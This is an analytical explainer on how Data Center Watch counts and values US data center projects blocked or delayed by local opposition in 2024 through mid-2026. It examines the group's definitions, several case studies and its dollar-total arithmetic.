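# How Data Center Watch counts blocked and delayed data center projects: the first and second quarters of 2026 compared

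## What Data Center Watch is and what it publishes

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects in the United States, worth about $130 billion, between January and March 2026. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the group's count for April to June as 45 projects worth $68 billion.

Data centers are buildings full of computer servers, and the largest new ones train and run AI systems. They use a lot of land and electricity, and often a lot of water for cooling. People who live near a proposed site tend to object to the noise, the prospect of higher power bills, or the loss of open land. Data Center Watch is a research project that tracks these disputes and publishes a count of blocked and delayed projects every few months. Roughly, "blocked" means the project has stopped, and "delayed" means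 the developer is still seeking approval on a later timetable.

### How a data center gets local approval

Counties, cities and towns make most of the decisions that can stop a data center. A developer often starts with land where local zoning does not allow a data center, and applies to have it rezoned. A planning commission reviews the application, holds a hearing and votes. In many places that vote is only advisory, and an elected body such as a city council or county board of supervisors decides. In Fort Worth, Texas, the zoning commission narrowly voted against a $750 million data center campus in July 2024, but the city council approved the zoning two months later. The case is one of 16 in Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*.

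Some projects need a special permit, also called a conditional use permit, which authorities grant or refuse case by case. The planning commission in Santa Clara, California, refused one in March 2024, but the developer appealed to the city council and won in August. Where zoning allows data centers "by right", a developer doesn't need a political vote. Loudoun County, Virginia, home to "Data Center Alley", has ended by-right approval for data centers, so every new proposal there now needs a discretionary decision, according to the engineering consultancy Exponent (2025).

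Local approval does not always settle whether a project gets built. Opponents can sue, and activist groups filed at least three lawsuits over the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway project in Prince William County, Virginia. They can also vote out the officials who supported a project, as in Warrenton, Virginia, where every council member who had backed an Amazon data center lost re-election. A state regulator may still have to approve the substation and power lines. Sometimes developers pull a project before a vote, as they did in Matthews, North Carolina, where they took one off the council agenda after the mayor told them it faced unanimous defeat, Fortune (2026) reported.

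A moratorium halts the approval or construction of new data centers across a whole local or state jurisdiction for a set time, usually while officials write rules. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) includes several from places where no developer had yet made a proposal, such as a six-month pause in Harpersville, Alabama, and one in Independence County, Arkansas, that runs through 2031. Because there is no project for such a moratorium to block, it adds nothing to a count of disrupted projects, though it may well keep developers from proposing any.

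### Who runs the project

Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, which calls itself an "AI safety and security company". Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026) describes the company as an "AI intelligence firm". 10a Labs tests AI systems for weaknesses, evaluates models and gathers intelligence on the misuse of AI. It lists frontier AI labs and large technology platforms among its customers. Miquel Vila, whom S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026) identifies as the project's lead analyst, usually speaks for Data Center Watch.

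Data Center Watch describes itself on its homepage as a boutique research firm. It offers free updates on the political risks facing American data center projects and sells more detailed reports. The likely buyers are developers, investors and technology companies that want to know where a project will run into trouble.

That business gives the group a reason to get individual cases right, because buyers who know the industry can check a project list against their own knowledge and have little use for one full of projects that were never in difficulty. But a firm that sells information about a risk also does better when the risk looks large, and the group's summaries lean that way. *125% Surge in Data Center Opposition* called the second quarter of 2025 a turning point, and *Data center opposition has consolidated* said the same of the second half of that year. The group then described the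 first quarter of 2026 as a structural shift and not a cyclical spike, which is a strong conclusion to draw from three months of data. Still, in September it published a much lower count for the second quarter, though Vila's comment to Bloomberg focused on the numbers of opposition groups and petition signatures, which were still increasing.

The parent company's customers include firms that depend on new data centers, but it is unclear whether that interest would favor a high count or a low one. A high count helps the industry argue that local boards have too much power, but it also suggests to investors that building is riskier than they thought and to opponents that protest works. In its first report, the group declined to judge the merits of activists' concerns and warned that blaming delays on opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape", since power supply, regulation and market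 conditions also delay projects. According to *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026), the report on the first quarter of 2026 also lists regulation and the state of the electrical grid as obstacles.

### Where the data come from

The group works from public material: local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements. Exponent says that large language models and human analysts compiled the first report together. The analysts continuously update their database and caution that some figures are estimates that may change.

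This method should be good at finding public disputes, because local papers cover crowded hearings and petition pages show how many people have signed. A project is much harder to find if the developer gives up on the site after a private conversation with the mayor. So it makes sense to take the "at least" in "at least 75 projects" literally. Once analysts find a stalled project, they also have to judge from the same news stories and filings whether opposition had much to do with it.

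Data Center Watch also counts the groups that oppose projects. It defines opposition broadly, including efforts to stop a data center or the transmission lines that would supply one, campaigns for stricter zoning or new taxes, and groups that fight new power plants, if their work could indirectly hinder data centers in the area. Some entries are neighbors with a social media page and no legal structure, who typically organize around one proposal. Others are formal organizations, such as local chapters of the Sierra Club, with staff and the money to go to court. Because an entry can represent a few households or a chapter of a national organization, the number of groups is a poor guide to the number of people involved.

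Petition signatures are also a rough measure, and a single petition can greatly change the total. In its first report, the group found a little over 31,000 signatures since 2022. In the second quarter of 2026, one petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000.

### Which projects are in scope

The first report covered 28 states. The group chose them because Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft, the largest cloud companies, had data centers of more than 50 megawatts (MW) in planning or development there. For scale, a 250 MW campus proposed in Wake County, North Carolina, would have six buildings on about 190 acres, according to Rogelberg.

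Data Center Watch used the 50 MW figure to pick states, and to pick the districts where it reviewed politicians' statements, but not as a minimum size for the projects it counts. It says that it tracks "large-scale" projects, but it gives no capacity for most of the 16 on its list, which range from the Digital Gateway down to a $100 million proposal in Cascade Locks, Oregon, and a single four-story building in Santa Clara. The list includes projects from developers other than the four cloud companies. Amazon is the developer of three of the projects, and other firms are behind the remaining 13.

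It is unclear whether the scope has widened since then, because the free web summaries for the second quarter of 2025, the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 don't list the states searched or give a minimum project size. TechSpot describes the 45 projects of the second quarter of 2026 as more than half of the large-scale developments that the group began tracking that quarter, so the count still appears to be limited to large projects, though without a stated threshold.

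Data Center Watch has clearly widened its search for opposition groups. It listed 142 groups in 24 states in its first report and 843 in 49 states, all but Hawaii, by the second quarter of 2026. If its search for projects widened in the same way, part of the growth in disrupted projects since 2025 comes from looking in more places, so comparisons with the first report need care. This matters less when comparing the first two quarters of 2026, because Data Center Watch already listed opponents in 49 states by the end of March, a figure that appears on both versions of its first-quarter page.

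This year the group also began tracking opposition in Europe, Australia, South Africa and elsewhere. The $68 billion figure covers only US projects.

### The editions so far

Data Center Watch has published five editions, and their periods differ in length.

| Edition | Months covered | Published | Project list |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | May 2024 to March 2025 as stated, with one case from July 2023 | Spring 2025 | Free |
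| Second quarter of 2025 | Late March to June 2025 | November 2025 | Not in the public summary |
| Second half of 2025 | July to December 2025 | Early 2026 | Paid report |
| First quarter of 2026 | January to March 2026 | June 2026 | Paid report |
| Second quarter of 2026 | April to June 2026 | September 2026 | Paid report |

Some of the publication dates come from press coverage. Exponent described the first report as new on May 15, 2025. *U.S. Data Center Buildout Hits Obstacles* (Egan, 2025) reported in early December that the group had issued the next edition in November. S&P Global was still quoting that edition in late January 2026. Vila discussed the totals for all of 2025 with Egan (2026) in *Data Center Opposition Growing Across States*, so they were public by April 8. The edition for the second half of 2025 probably appeared between late January and April 8, 2026.

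The first report gives its "research timeline" as May 2024 to March 2025, but the Cascade Locks cancellation dates from July 2023. The report also refers to the past two years, and the website menu labels the edition "2023-Q1 2025". The timeline most likely describes when the researchers did their work. In the later editions, the same label seems to mean the months in which projects ran into trouble.

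Vila's yearly totals fit this reading. He told Egan that 10a Labs had tracked one disrupted project in 2023 and 15 in 2024, which add up to the 16 on the first report's list. None of the 16 first met resistance in 2025. The report nominally runs to March 2025, but it includes events from that year only as updates on older cases, so its count is in effect for 2023 and 2024.

Data Center Watch covered the second half of 2025 in one edition, and the public summary does not give separate figures for the third and fourth quarters. The only public summary of a single quarter before 2026 is the one for the second quarter of 2025.

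As of early December 2026, Data Center Watch does not appear to have published an edition for July to September. The last two editions came out roughly ten and twelve weeks after their quarters ended, so the next would be due in mid or late December on the same schedule. Third-quarter figures already in the news come from other sources. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports 16 stopped projects, based on a separate tracker called Relae.

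### What is free and what is sold

The first report is free to read in full. It gives the location, developer, outcome and an account of what happened for each of its 16 projects, and a dollar value for 13 of them. Anyone can check a project against local news coverage and judge whether it was classified correctly.

Since then the group has given away the headline numbers and charged for the rest. The sale page for Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update* listed the report at $2,500. For the second half of 2025, the group offered an eight-slide presentation for general audiences and, at a price given on request, a 36-page analysis with the full project-level data. It sells the first quarter of 2026 in much the same way, with a short slide deck and an in-depth report with the project data. Readers who want to buy the report on the second quarter of 2026 have to write to the group.

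An outsider who wants to check the 2026 counts therefore has the totals but no free list of the projects behind them. The newsletter helps a little, since it covers individual fights as they happen. In March 2026, for instance, it reported that Archbald Borough in Pennsylvania had voted 5–0 to deny a data center campus called Project Scott, which organized residents opposed. That looks like one of the 75 projects counted as blocked in the first quarter, but confirming it requires the paid report.

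## What counts as "blocked" and what counts as "delayed"

The first report contains the only public definitions of "blocked" and "delayed", in one short paragraph each. Several of the 16 projects in that report fit the definitions badly. The poor fit matters a lot to anyone who wants to know how many data centers opponents have stopped, but less for the headline count, which adds blocked and delayed projects together.

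### The two definitions

Data Center Watch counts a project as blocked when its development has been "definitively halted," either because local authorities denied a permit or because the developer voluntarily withdrew the proposal in response to local opposition. Read literally, the definition requires opposition only for withdrawals, so it would include a project that a county denied a permit over a bad traffic study, even if nobody had protested. The report should still exclude such a project, because its stated focus is setbacks driven mainly by organized activists.

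In practice, the group applies the "blocked" label more loosely than its definition suggests. None of the six blocked projects in the first report ended with a final permit denial. Developers withdrew four of them. In Peculiar, Missouri, the town removed data centers from its zoning ordinance while a $1.5 billion proposal was back with the planners for reconsideration. In Cascade Locks, the port authority dropped the project after voters recalled two officials who had supported it. Both projects had clearly stopped, so the label is fair, but neither case is strictly a permit denial or a withdrawal. A clearer example of a refusal is not among the 16. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, the Board of Supervisors rejected a rezoning that a data center needed, which effectively killed the project, according to Inside Climate News' *Report Highlights Community Pushback Stalling $64 Billion in Data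 Center Development Nationwide*.

Data Center Watch counts a project as delayed if something has disrupted its original timeline but the developer is still seeking permits and regulatory approval. The possible causes it lists are extended regulatory reviews, temporary permit denials, legal challenges, and opposition strong enough to make the developer modify or postpone its plans.

Several of the ten delayed projects had already lost a vote. In Culpeper County, Virginia, the planning commission unanimously rejected a 426-acre rezoning in June 2024, and later that month planners in Prince William County voted 6–1 against an Amazon data center in Manassas. The group treats both setbacks as "temporary" and lists the projects as delayed, because each county's elected board had yet to make the final decision. That seems right, since the Fort Worth project also lost its first vote and then won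 approval.

The definition of "delayed" sets no minimum length, so a postponed hearing could in principle count as much as a two-year lawsuit. The report gives a length for only two of the ten delays: at least a year for Amazon's project in Warrenton and five months for the Santa Clara project. The definition also doesn't specify where the "original timeline" comes from or when a project that was once late should stop being counted as "delayed".

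### The two special rules

If a developer revives a blocked project, Data Center Watch reclassifies it as delayed, on the grounds that activists have disrupted its original schedule. A "definitively" blocked project is therefore one that appeared to be permanently stopped when the analysts last updated their database.

The first report's closest example is Plaza 500, a data center that Starwood Capital Group proposed near homes in Fairfax County, Virginia. The county planning commission deferred it indefinitely in November 2022, and an observer in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that it would not be built. Starwood filed again in February 2024 and got initial approval from the county's board that September. By March 2025 the project was waiting for a state decision on its substation and power lines, and Data Center Watch listed it as delayed.

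Under the other rule, when a company withdraws a project and then submits a similar proposal for a different site nearby, Data Center Watch treats the new proposal as a separate project. The original stays classified as blocked, and the new proposal presumably enters the count only if it is itself blocked or delayed.

This nearby-site rule only determines how to count a second proposal, and the report describes local objections to all six blocked projects. Exponent (2025) misread the rule to mean that several large projects on the blocked list had simply moved, without facing local opposition.

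### Whether later editions changed the definitions

No public source confirms that the 2026 counts use the 2025 definitions. The free summary for the first quarter of 2026 uses "blocked", "delayed" and "disrupted" without defining them, and the September newsletter that announced the second-quarter edition doesn't define them either. In his interview with Rogelberg and his remarks to Bloomberg, quoted by TechSpot, Vila discussed the growth and spread of the opposition, not how his team classifies projects. The paid reports may well contain definitions, and those could differ from the 2025 ones. Applying the 2025 definitions to the 2026 counts is therefore an assumption, though probably a safe one, since the group has kept the same two labels throughout.

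The range of causes seems to have widened a little. In its summary for the second quarter of 2025, Data Center Watch linked the "suspension" of major projects in Minnesota and South Dakota to lawmakers rolling back tax breaks. A lost tax break isn't a permit denial, a lawsuit or a slow review, and "suspended" isn't one of the two labels. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* then added moratoria and challenges to "by-right" development to the causes it listed. A moratorium that affects a pending application could count as an extended regulatory review, so Data Center Watch seems to be applying its old definition to new tactics rather than using a new definition. Still, it doesn't explain in the summaries whether a project held up by a one-year moratorium is blocked or delayed.

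Data Center Watch doesn't seem to count every project that attracts a protest. In the second quarter of 2025, opposition groups targeted 30 projects, and Data Center Watch counted 20 of them as blocked or delayed. So there is some threshold between a protest and a disruption, even if the group has never described it publicly. TechSpot calls the 75 projects from the first quarter of 2026 "contested", which understates their status, because a project has to be more than contested to be counted.

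### Four cases that test the labels

**Tract in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona.** Tract withdrew a $14 billion project in May 2024, after residents pressed local authorities not to approve the rezoning. They objected to the height of the buildings, the noise, and the strain on local resources. Three months later, Tract announced a similar project near the airport in the Buckeye area, after talking to the authorities and winning the mayor's support.

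Under the nearby-site rule, the original project counts as "blocked" because Tract withdrew it in response to opposition, and the replacement counts as a separate project. The label describes what happened to Tract's business less clearly. The company announced another site in the same area within a few months, so from its side the loss looks more like a setback than a defeat. But for the residents who objected, the project was gone, and an investor in the first site would see it the same way.

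So the rule suits a firm that sells information about risk at particular sites. It works much less well for measuring how much computing capacity the country has lost, and the difference is large here because Tract alone accounts for most of the value the first report counts as blocked.

DC Blox wanted to build up to 195,000 square feet of data center space, with a capacity of 50 MW, in Henrico County, Virginia, near Richmond. The county planning commission deferred the plan in July 2024 over noise and appearance, and the company withdrew it in November. In February 2025, DC Blox announced a new plan for a single-story, 65,000-square-foot building on the same site, farther from homes and on a part of the property that needs no rezoning. The company still needed the county to approve a site plan.

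The nearby-site rule can't apply, because the company never left the site. The revival rule seems to apply, and it would make the project "delayed". The definition of "delayed" also includes cases where opposition forces a developer to modify its plans, which fits this project well. But Data Center Watch kept the project under "blocked", even though its entry describes the new plan.

That choice is defensible. The new building is a third the size, and the 50 MW version is probably not coming back, so an analyst might see the second plan as a different project. But the published rules cover a similar project on a new site and a revived project, not a much smaller project on the old site. A reader who applied them as written would classify this project as "delayed".

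Provident Realty Advisors faced hostile public hearings over its proposed data center in Burns Harbor, Indiana, in the summer of 2024 and withdrew its petition on October 2. It said it planned to modify the proposal and address residents' concerns, but as of March 2025 it had not submitted anything new. The report describes the project as "in limbo".

One of the two ways a project can count as "blocked" is for the developer to withdraw it voluntarily in response to local opposition, as Provident did. The label "delayed" is correct only if the withdrawal was not definitive and Provident was still working toward approval. The evidence for both conditions is Provident's own statement of its plans, which is weak because a developer has good reasons to say it will return. It may want to reassure investors or avoid selling its land cheaply. The label is defensible for October 2024, but it becomes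 less so the longer Provident goes without a new filing.

Provident also appears on the blocked list, for a $1.3 billion proposal in the neighboring town of Chesterton that it withdrew in June 2024. Data Center Watch treated that withdrawal as final. The main difference between the two cases is that Provident announced plans to revise the Burns Harbor proposal but not the Chesterton one. If Burns Harbor was in effect the replacement for Chesterton, Provident's search for a site in this part of Indiana produced two entries, as expected under the nearby-site rule.

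The Culpeper County project raises the same doubt. Its developer asked the board to postpone its decision, but the report calls the project "inactive" and notes that activists are watching for its "reactivation". Neither term fits well with a project whose developer is supposed to be still seeking approval.

Province Group proposed a 300 MW campus in Midlothian, Powhatan County, Virginia. The planning commission deferred it in July 2024, and the county approved it 3–2 on October 28. The report acknowledges that the project "has secured approval" but still lists it as delayed, for two reasons. The utility, Dominion Energy, would need to build a new substation and power lines, which could become "another source of delays", and activists were still looking for ways to stop the project.

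Neither special rule applies, so the label has to come from the basic definition, which only partly fits. The deferral did disrupt the timeline, by about three months, but the developer had the local approval it wanted, and the rest of the entry is about delays that might happen later. Plaza 500 also had county approval and needed a substation, but a state regulator was already considering that substation and opponents were attending the hearings, so the project was still waiting for a decision. The report describes no such proceeding in Powhatan. "Delayed" would have been accurate there in September 2024, but by March 2025 a better description was "approved after a delay", and the group has no label for that. The Santa Clara data center, approved on appeal and moving ahead, also lacks a fitting label.

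If these are mistakes, they don't all have the same effect. Moving DC Blox to "delayed" and Burns Harbor to "blocked" would change the split between the two labels but not the combined total. If "delayed" doesn't fit Powhatan and Santa Clara, they shouldn't be counted at all, and removing them would lower the headline figure.

### Whether opposition caused the setback

The headline figures also depend on a claim about cause. In its summary for the first quarter of 2026, Data Center Watch describes the 75 projects as disrupted "by local opposition", while the title of the first report uses "amid local opposition". The group treats the two words as interchangeable, but "by" is the stronger claim. It is true only if the project would otherwise have stayed on schedule, or at least closer to it, whereas "amid" requires only that people were protesting while the project ran late.

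Data Center Watch counts fights over transmission lines and power plants as opposition, along with fights over data centers themselves. This broad definition is reasonable because a data center can't run without power, so blocking its transmission line may stop it as surely as denying its permit. The residents fighting Plaza 500 turned their attention to the substation after the county approved the building. Power plants are harder to classify. A group that opposes a gas plant because of its emissions may have no view on the data center that would buy some of the electricity, but if the plant is delayed by a year, the data center may be too. Under the broad definition, an analyst could call that local opposition to a data center, though few of the people involved would describe it that way.

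The definition was written to help the group compile its list of organizations. It specifies who counts as an opponent, but not how much influence opponents must have had before the group blames them for a setback. A petition with 40 signatures and a lawsuit that wins a court order both count as opposition, but the lawsuit is much more likely to explain a missed construction date.

The report warns against blaming delays on opposition alone and advises assessing each project individually, which is sensible but hard to reconcile with a single total for all of them. In Powhatan, for example, Dominion would need time to build a substation even if no resident opposed the project, so some of any future delay would be unrelated to protest. Shortages of this kind are common. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) lists power constraints and scarce grid equipment alongside community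 opposition as reasons that projects due in 2026 are running late.

"Regulatory" delays often result from opposition. Exponent correctly points out that permitting processes and regulatory changes held up many of the projects in the first report. But permitting often slows down because many residents come to hearings, and councils often change the rules because voters ask them to. Peculiar's ban on data centers, for example, was a regulatory change that a residents' group called "Don't Dump Data in Peculiar" had campaigned for.

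Local opposition sometimes comes from the government. In King George County, Virginia, the board of supervisors approved a $6 billion Amazon project in December 2023, and a newly elected board voted a few months later to renegotiate the deal. Residents had already complained about the effect on infrastructure, but by then the dispute was mainly between Amazon and the supervisors, who wanted better infrastructure and wider buffers around the site. Counting this as local opposition is reasonable, although people usually associate the term with protests by residents.

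### A mixed case from 2026

The 250 MW project in Wake County, North Carolina, that opens Rogelberg's article on the first-quarter report is a good test case because the people involved have given different accounts of why it ended.

In September 2025, Natelli Investments, a Maryland developer, proposed the New Hill Digital Campus on farmland next to a nuclear power plant. The land was outside Apex's town limits, so Natelli asked the town to annex and rezone it. According to Bisnow's *Apex Data Center Scrapped*, opposition began as soon as Natelli requested the rezoning, and more than 5,000 people signed a petition against the project. Natelli withdrew both applications on March 5, 2026.

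According to the company's statement, which Wiskirchen quotes in full, Natelli was withdrawing while the town debated the zoning changes "necessary to permit data center development". The statement doesn't mention the protests. The developer needed the changes because Apex's ordinance did not yet allow data centers, and the town had not decided whether to make them. Accounts that mention only "zoning changes" can wrongly suggest that Apex had tightened its rules against the project.

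Michael Natelli, the firm's executive vice president, was more frank with the Triangle Business Journal. In remarks that Bisnow repeats, he said the project was "no closer to getting a decision" and that Apex lacked the political appetite for it. Terry Mahaffey, the town's mayor pro tem, attributed the pullback to timing. In *Data center developer pulls back from Apex for now* (Bae, 2026), he said the developer had an "aggressive timetable" that may not have fit the town's process.

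All three explanations can be true at once. Apex had no rules for data centers and would have needed months to write them even if nobody had objected, and a more patient developer might have waited. But the 5,000 signatures almost certainly contributed to the lack of political appetite. A council under no pressure could have moved faster, or at least signaled that it planned to approve the project. It seems fair to count opposition as a main cause, though not the only one, and an entry in a table of disrupted projects would not show the others.

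"Blocked" fits this project better than "delayed", because Natelli had stopped seeking approval and had not promised a revised plan. Mahaffey wrote in his newsletter that the project was over. But Natelli said it would decide what to do if the town ever allowed data centers, and that might be enough for "delayed" if the group followed its treatment of Burns Harbor.

The Apex town council then unanimously passed a moratorium that began on April 28, 2026. Under the town's ordinance, it lasts until April 27, 2027, or until the council approves rules for data centers, whichever comes first. INDY Week reported that it was uncertain whether Natelli would try again afterward. If it does, the project, blocked in 2026, would count as delayed under the revival rule.

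Data Center Watch's *Briefing 03/13/2026* (2026) covers the withdrawal and the proposed moratorium but does not label the project "blocked" or "delayed". The project is probably one of the 75 in the first-quarter count.

### Should delays count at all?

There is a decent case for a broad "delayed" category, because waiting costs developers money. They may be paying interest or holding options on land, and a customer who needs computing capacity by a certain date can sign with someone else. FTI Consulting's *Speed to Compute* argues that the main threats to a data center's schedule have shifted from engineering problems to local ones. But FTI advises companies on such problems and relies on Data Center Watch's own first-quarter figures, so its view is not independent support for them.

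A better argument for counting delays is that they often come before cancellations. DC Blox's plan was deferred for four months before the company gave up on it. Peculiar's aldermen sent a proposal back for reconsideration in August 2024, and the ban followed in October. Natelli waited about six months for a decision and then left. A tracker that counted only canceled projects would not have listed any of the three until it ended, so it would have given investors no early warning.

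Counting delays also makes the total less dependent on what developers announce. Companies rarely announce that they have dropped a project, and many just stop mentioning it, as seems to have happened in Culpeper County. Because these projects are so hard to classify as "blocked" or "delayed", the combined figure is in one way more reliable than either count alone.

The combined figure counts very different outcomes equally. Santa Clara's five-month wait, which ended in approval, counts as one disrupted project, and so does the end of the Chesterton proposal. Because the "delayed" category has no minimum length and projects never leave it, it can also accumulate projects that are doing fine.

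The "original timeline" is another weak point. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, has criticized a different tracker's "cancelled or delayed" figure because so many of the projects were speculative. Developers had announced them on preliminary power estimates, often without financing or equipment orders, and they were never likely to open on time. The criticism partly applies to Data Center Watch, which mostly deals with projects that are still seeking approval, and some of their schedules were surely optimistic. Rogelberg notes that the group's first-quarter report describes residents organizing over the rumor of a data center before anyone had filed anything. A project at that stage hardly has a timeline to disrupt, though it is unclear whether the group counts any of these.

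Some headlines about the group's figures shorten "blocked or delayed" to "blocked". Uko (2026) did this in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, and The Next Web did the same for the first quarter in *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*, although the article's text has the full phrase. Someone who reads only the headlines may think that opponents stopped all of these projects for good.

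In the first report, six of the 16 projects were blocked and ten were delayed. The delayed projects, which might still go ahead, made up $46 billion of the $64 billion total. Data Center Watch's later free summaries give only the combined figure, so they don't show whether most of the 75 projects from early 2026 were blocked or delayed.

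## How a project's dollar value is set and added up

Data Center Watch gets its dollar totals by adding up the publicly disclosed investment figures for each blocked or delayed project. The clearest evidence is in its summary for July to December 2025, which gives the year's disrupted projects "publicly disclosed values totaling at least $156 billion". The first report is more useful because it lists a value for most of the projects, so anyone can redo the sum.

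### Rebuilding the $64 billion

The first report's 16 projects, from the largest disclosed value to the smallest, are:

| Project | Label | Disclosed value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Gateway, Prince William County, Virginia | Delayed | $24.7 billion | 38% |
| Tract, Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona | Blocked | $14 billion | 22% |
| Culpeper Acquisitions, Culpeper County, Virginia | Delayed | $12 billion | 19% |
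| Amazon, King George County, Virginia | Delayed | $6 billion | 9% |
| Province Group, Powhatan County, Virginia | Delayed | $3 billion | 5% |
| Diode Ventures, Peculiar, Missouri | Blocked | $1.5 billion | 2% |
| Provident, Chesterton, Indiana | Blocked | $1.3 billion | 2% |
| Rock Creek, Fort Worth, Texas | Delayed | $750 million | 1% |
| DC Blox, Henrico County, Virginia | Blocked | $500 million | 1% |
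| Headwaters, Fauquier County, Virginia | Blocked | $400 million | 1% |
| Plaza 500, Fairfax County, Virginia | Delayed | $165 million | Under 1% |
| Roundhouse, Cascade Locks, Oregon | Blocked | $100 million | Under 1% |
| GI Partners, Santa Clara, California | Delayed | $79 million | Under 1% |
| Amazon, Warrenton, Virginia | Delayed | Undisclosed | None |
| Provident, Burns Harbor, Indiana | Delayed | Undisclosed | None |
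| Amazon, Manassas, Virginia | Delayed | Undisclosed | None |

The blocked projects total $17.8 billion (14 + 1.5 + 1.3 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1). The delayed projects total $46.7 billion (24.7 + 12 + 6 + 3 + 0.75 + 0.165 + 0.079). Together they total about $64.5 billion.

Data Center Watch printed these sums as $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed. The second figure should round to $47 billion, but the total would then be $65 billion, so the group may have trimmed the delayed figure to match the $64 billion headline. Apart from this trivial difference, the parts add up to the published total, with no sign that the group adjusted for how long a delay lasted or how likely a project was to go ahead.

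### A few projects make up most of the total

The Digital Gateway alone makes up 38% of the $64 billion, and the three largest projects make up 79%. The six projects worth less than $1 billion each total about $2 billion, or 3%. The median disclosed value is $1.3 billion, and the mean is about $5 billion.

The dollar total mostly depends on whether a handful of very large proposals were blocked or delayed in the months covered. If the analysts had put the Digital Gateway in a different edition, the first report's count would have fallen only from 16 to 15, but its dollar total would have fallen to about $40 billion, which a reader could easily mistake for a collapse in opposition.

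Later figures look just as lopsided. Data Center Watch counted 20 disrupted projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Vila later put the full-year total at 48 or more projects and $156 billion, according to Fortune. If both figures come from the same database, the second quarter had about 42% of the year's projects but 63% of their value. A few very large campuses would explain the gap, but confirming that would require the project list.

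### Projects with no disclosed value

Three of the 16 projects are counted but add nothing to the dollar total. Two are Amazon's, and the third is Provident's proposal in Burns Harbor.

The missing values would probably raise the first report's total by about 5% at most, though this is a crude estimate. The report's two projects with both a floor area and a value, DC Blox and Province Group, are worth roughly $2,000 to $2,600 per square foot. At those rates, the 220,000 square feet Amazon planned in Warrenton would be worth around $500 million. If Burns Harbor was about the size of Provident's $1.3 billion proposal next door, and the 52 acres in Manassas had a value per acre between those of the Fauquier and Culpeper projects, the three projects together would add perhaps $2 billion to $3.5 billion.

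The effect could be much larger in another edition, because a single undisclosed campus on the scale of the Digital Gateway would outweigh everything else missing. Developers of large projects are also often secretive. The report cites speculation that Google or Meta would use the Culpeper site, but the application names only Culpeper Acquisitions.

Disclosure may also improve over time. In September 2026, Data Center Watch reported that some states had restricted the nondisclosure agreements that developers ask local officials to sign. If that makes more investment figures public, the group's totals will rise even if opponents disrupt the same projects.

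### Two entries that don't match

Data Center Watch lists GI Partners' data center in Santa Clara at $79 million, which is the sale price of the property at 2805 Bowers Avenue, according to the report. The four-story data center the company wanted to build there would almost certainly cost several times more.

The entry for Amazon's project in Warrenton also gives a land price, $39 million for 42 acres, but here the analysts left it out of the total and marked the investment "undisclosed".

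The group could defend either treatment if it used the same one for both projects. A land price is a real number, but it is a poor guide to a data center's size, so "undisclosed" is the better choice. Listing Santa Clara as undisclosed would take $79 million off the total, and counting Warrenton at its land price would add $39 million. Either change is too small to affect the rounded total.

The mismatch suggests that the analysts either had no firm rule for what counts as an investment figure or didn't always follow it. A similar error in the 2026 lists could involve a much bigger site, and only buyers can check those lists.

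### What an announced investment is

A disclosed value is usually the amount a developer has announced it will spend on the whole development. Large campuses are built in phases, so that amount can cover many years of construction. For example, Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, is already running, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that its capital cost will rise from an estimated $9.0 billion so far to $15.0 billion by the third quarter of 2028.

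Developers have reason to announce a high investment figure because it makes the promised tax revenue look better to a county board and may help attract investors and tenants. The later phases are also the least certain part of any plan, and SemiAnalysis sees a "structural oversupply" of speculative early-stage projects. The figure for one of those projects reflects what the developer hopes to spend more than what it has budgeted.

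The figures also don't all cover the same things. DC Blox's $500 million for 50 MW and Province Group's $3 billion for 300 MW both come to $10 million per megawatt, while Epoch AI's estimate for Omaha is about $38 million per megawatt. Part of the gap may come from different ways of measuring capacity, but the main reason is probably that Epoch AI includes the AI chips, which cost far more than the building around them. A developer that plans to rent out space has little reason to include its tenants' servers in an announcement, but a technology company building for itself might well include its own. A total that combines both kinds of figure can change with the mix of developers, even if the number and size of the buildings stay the same.

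Epoch AI, a research institute, avoids some of this by not relying on announced totals. According to its *Methodology*, its researchers study satellite images, permits and company disclosures, then use models to estimate each site's power capacity, computing capacity and cost. Data Center Watch couldn't copy the whole method, because satellite images don't show projects that never broke ground. But it could make projects easier to compare by applying one standard cost per megawatt to every proposal with a known capacity, or by publishing the megawatts.

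### Neither spent nor lost

Most of these projects had not started construction, so developers had not yet spent most of the money in the totals. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* misreads the figure when it says in its headline that opposition "has cost $130 billion" in the first quarter of 2026. A developer that withdraws before a rezoning vote loses its expected profit and what it has paid for lawyers, engineers and options on land, but it can still spend the construction budget elsewhere.

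The smallest value on the first report's list, $79 million for the Santa Clara property, is the only one that clearly represents money already paid. GI Partners didn't lose that money, since the city approved its data center.

The totals are also hard to compare with annual spending, because a project's announced value may be spread over many years. In May 2026, Fortune put blocked projects at between 8% and 20% of one year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies. That range fits the group's totals of $64 billion and $156 billion divided by the $785 billion that the credit rating agency Moody's forecast six companies would spend in 2026. But if the companies behind the $156 billion had planned to spend it evenly over five years, they would have spent about $31 billion a year, or 4% of the forecast. The totals also include delayed projects, whose developers may still spend the money.

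### Delays count at full value

Data Center Watch counts a delayed project at its full disclosed value, however short the delay. For example, Province Group's campus in Powhatan County adds $3 billion to the total for a deferral of about three months.

If the company had already borrowed the full $3 billion at 8% interest, a three-month delay would have cost it $60 million, or 2% of the amount counted in the total. It would probably have borrowed much less at that stage, so the interest would have been lower. A delay can cost more than interest if a customer leaves or equipment prices rise, and a long lawsuit can end a project. But for a short delay that ends in approval, the project's full value is a very poor measure of the damage.

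Weighting each project by the length of its delay would be better in principle, but hard to do during a dispute. The simple sum has the advantage that outsiders with the list of projects can reproduce it.

### Which errors push the total up, and which push it down

The total is probably lower than the announced value of every disrupted project, because the analysts miss some projects, give others no value, and recorded at least one at the price of its land.

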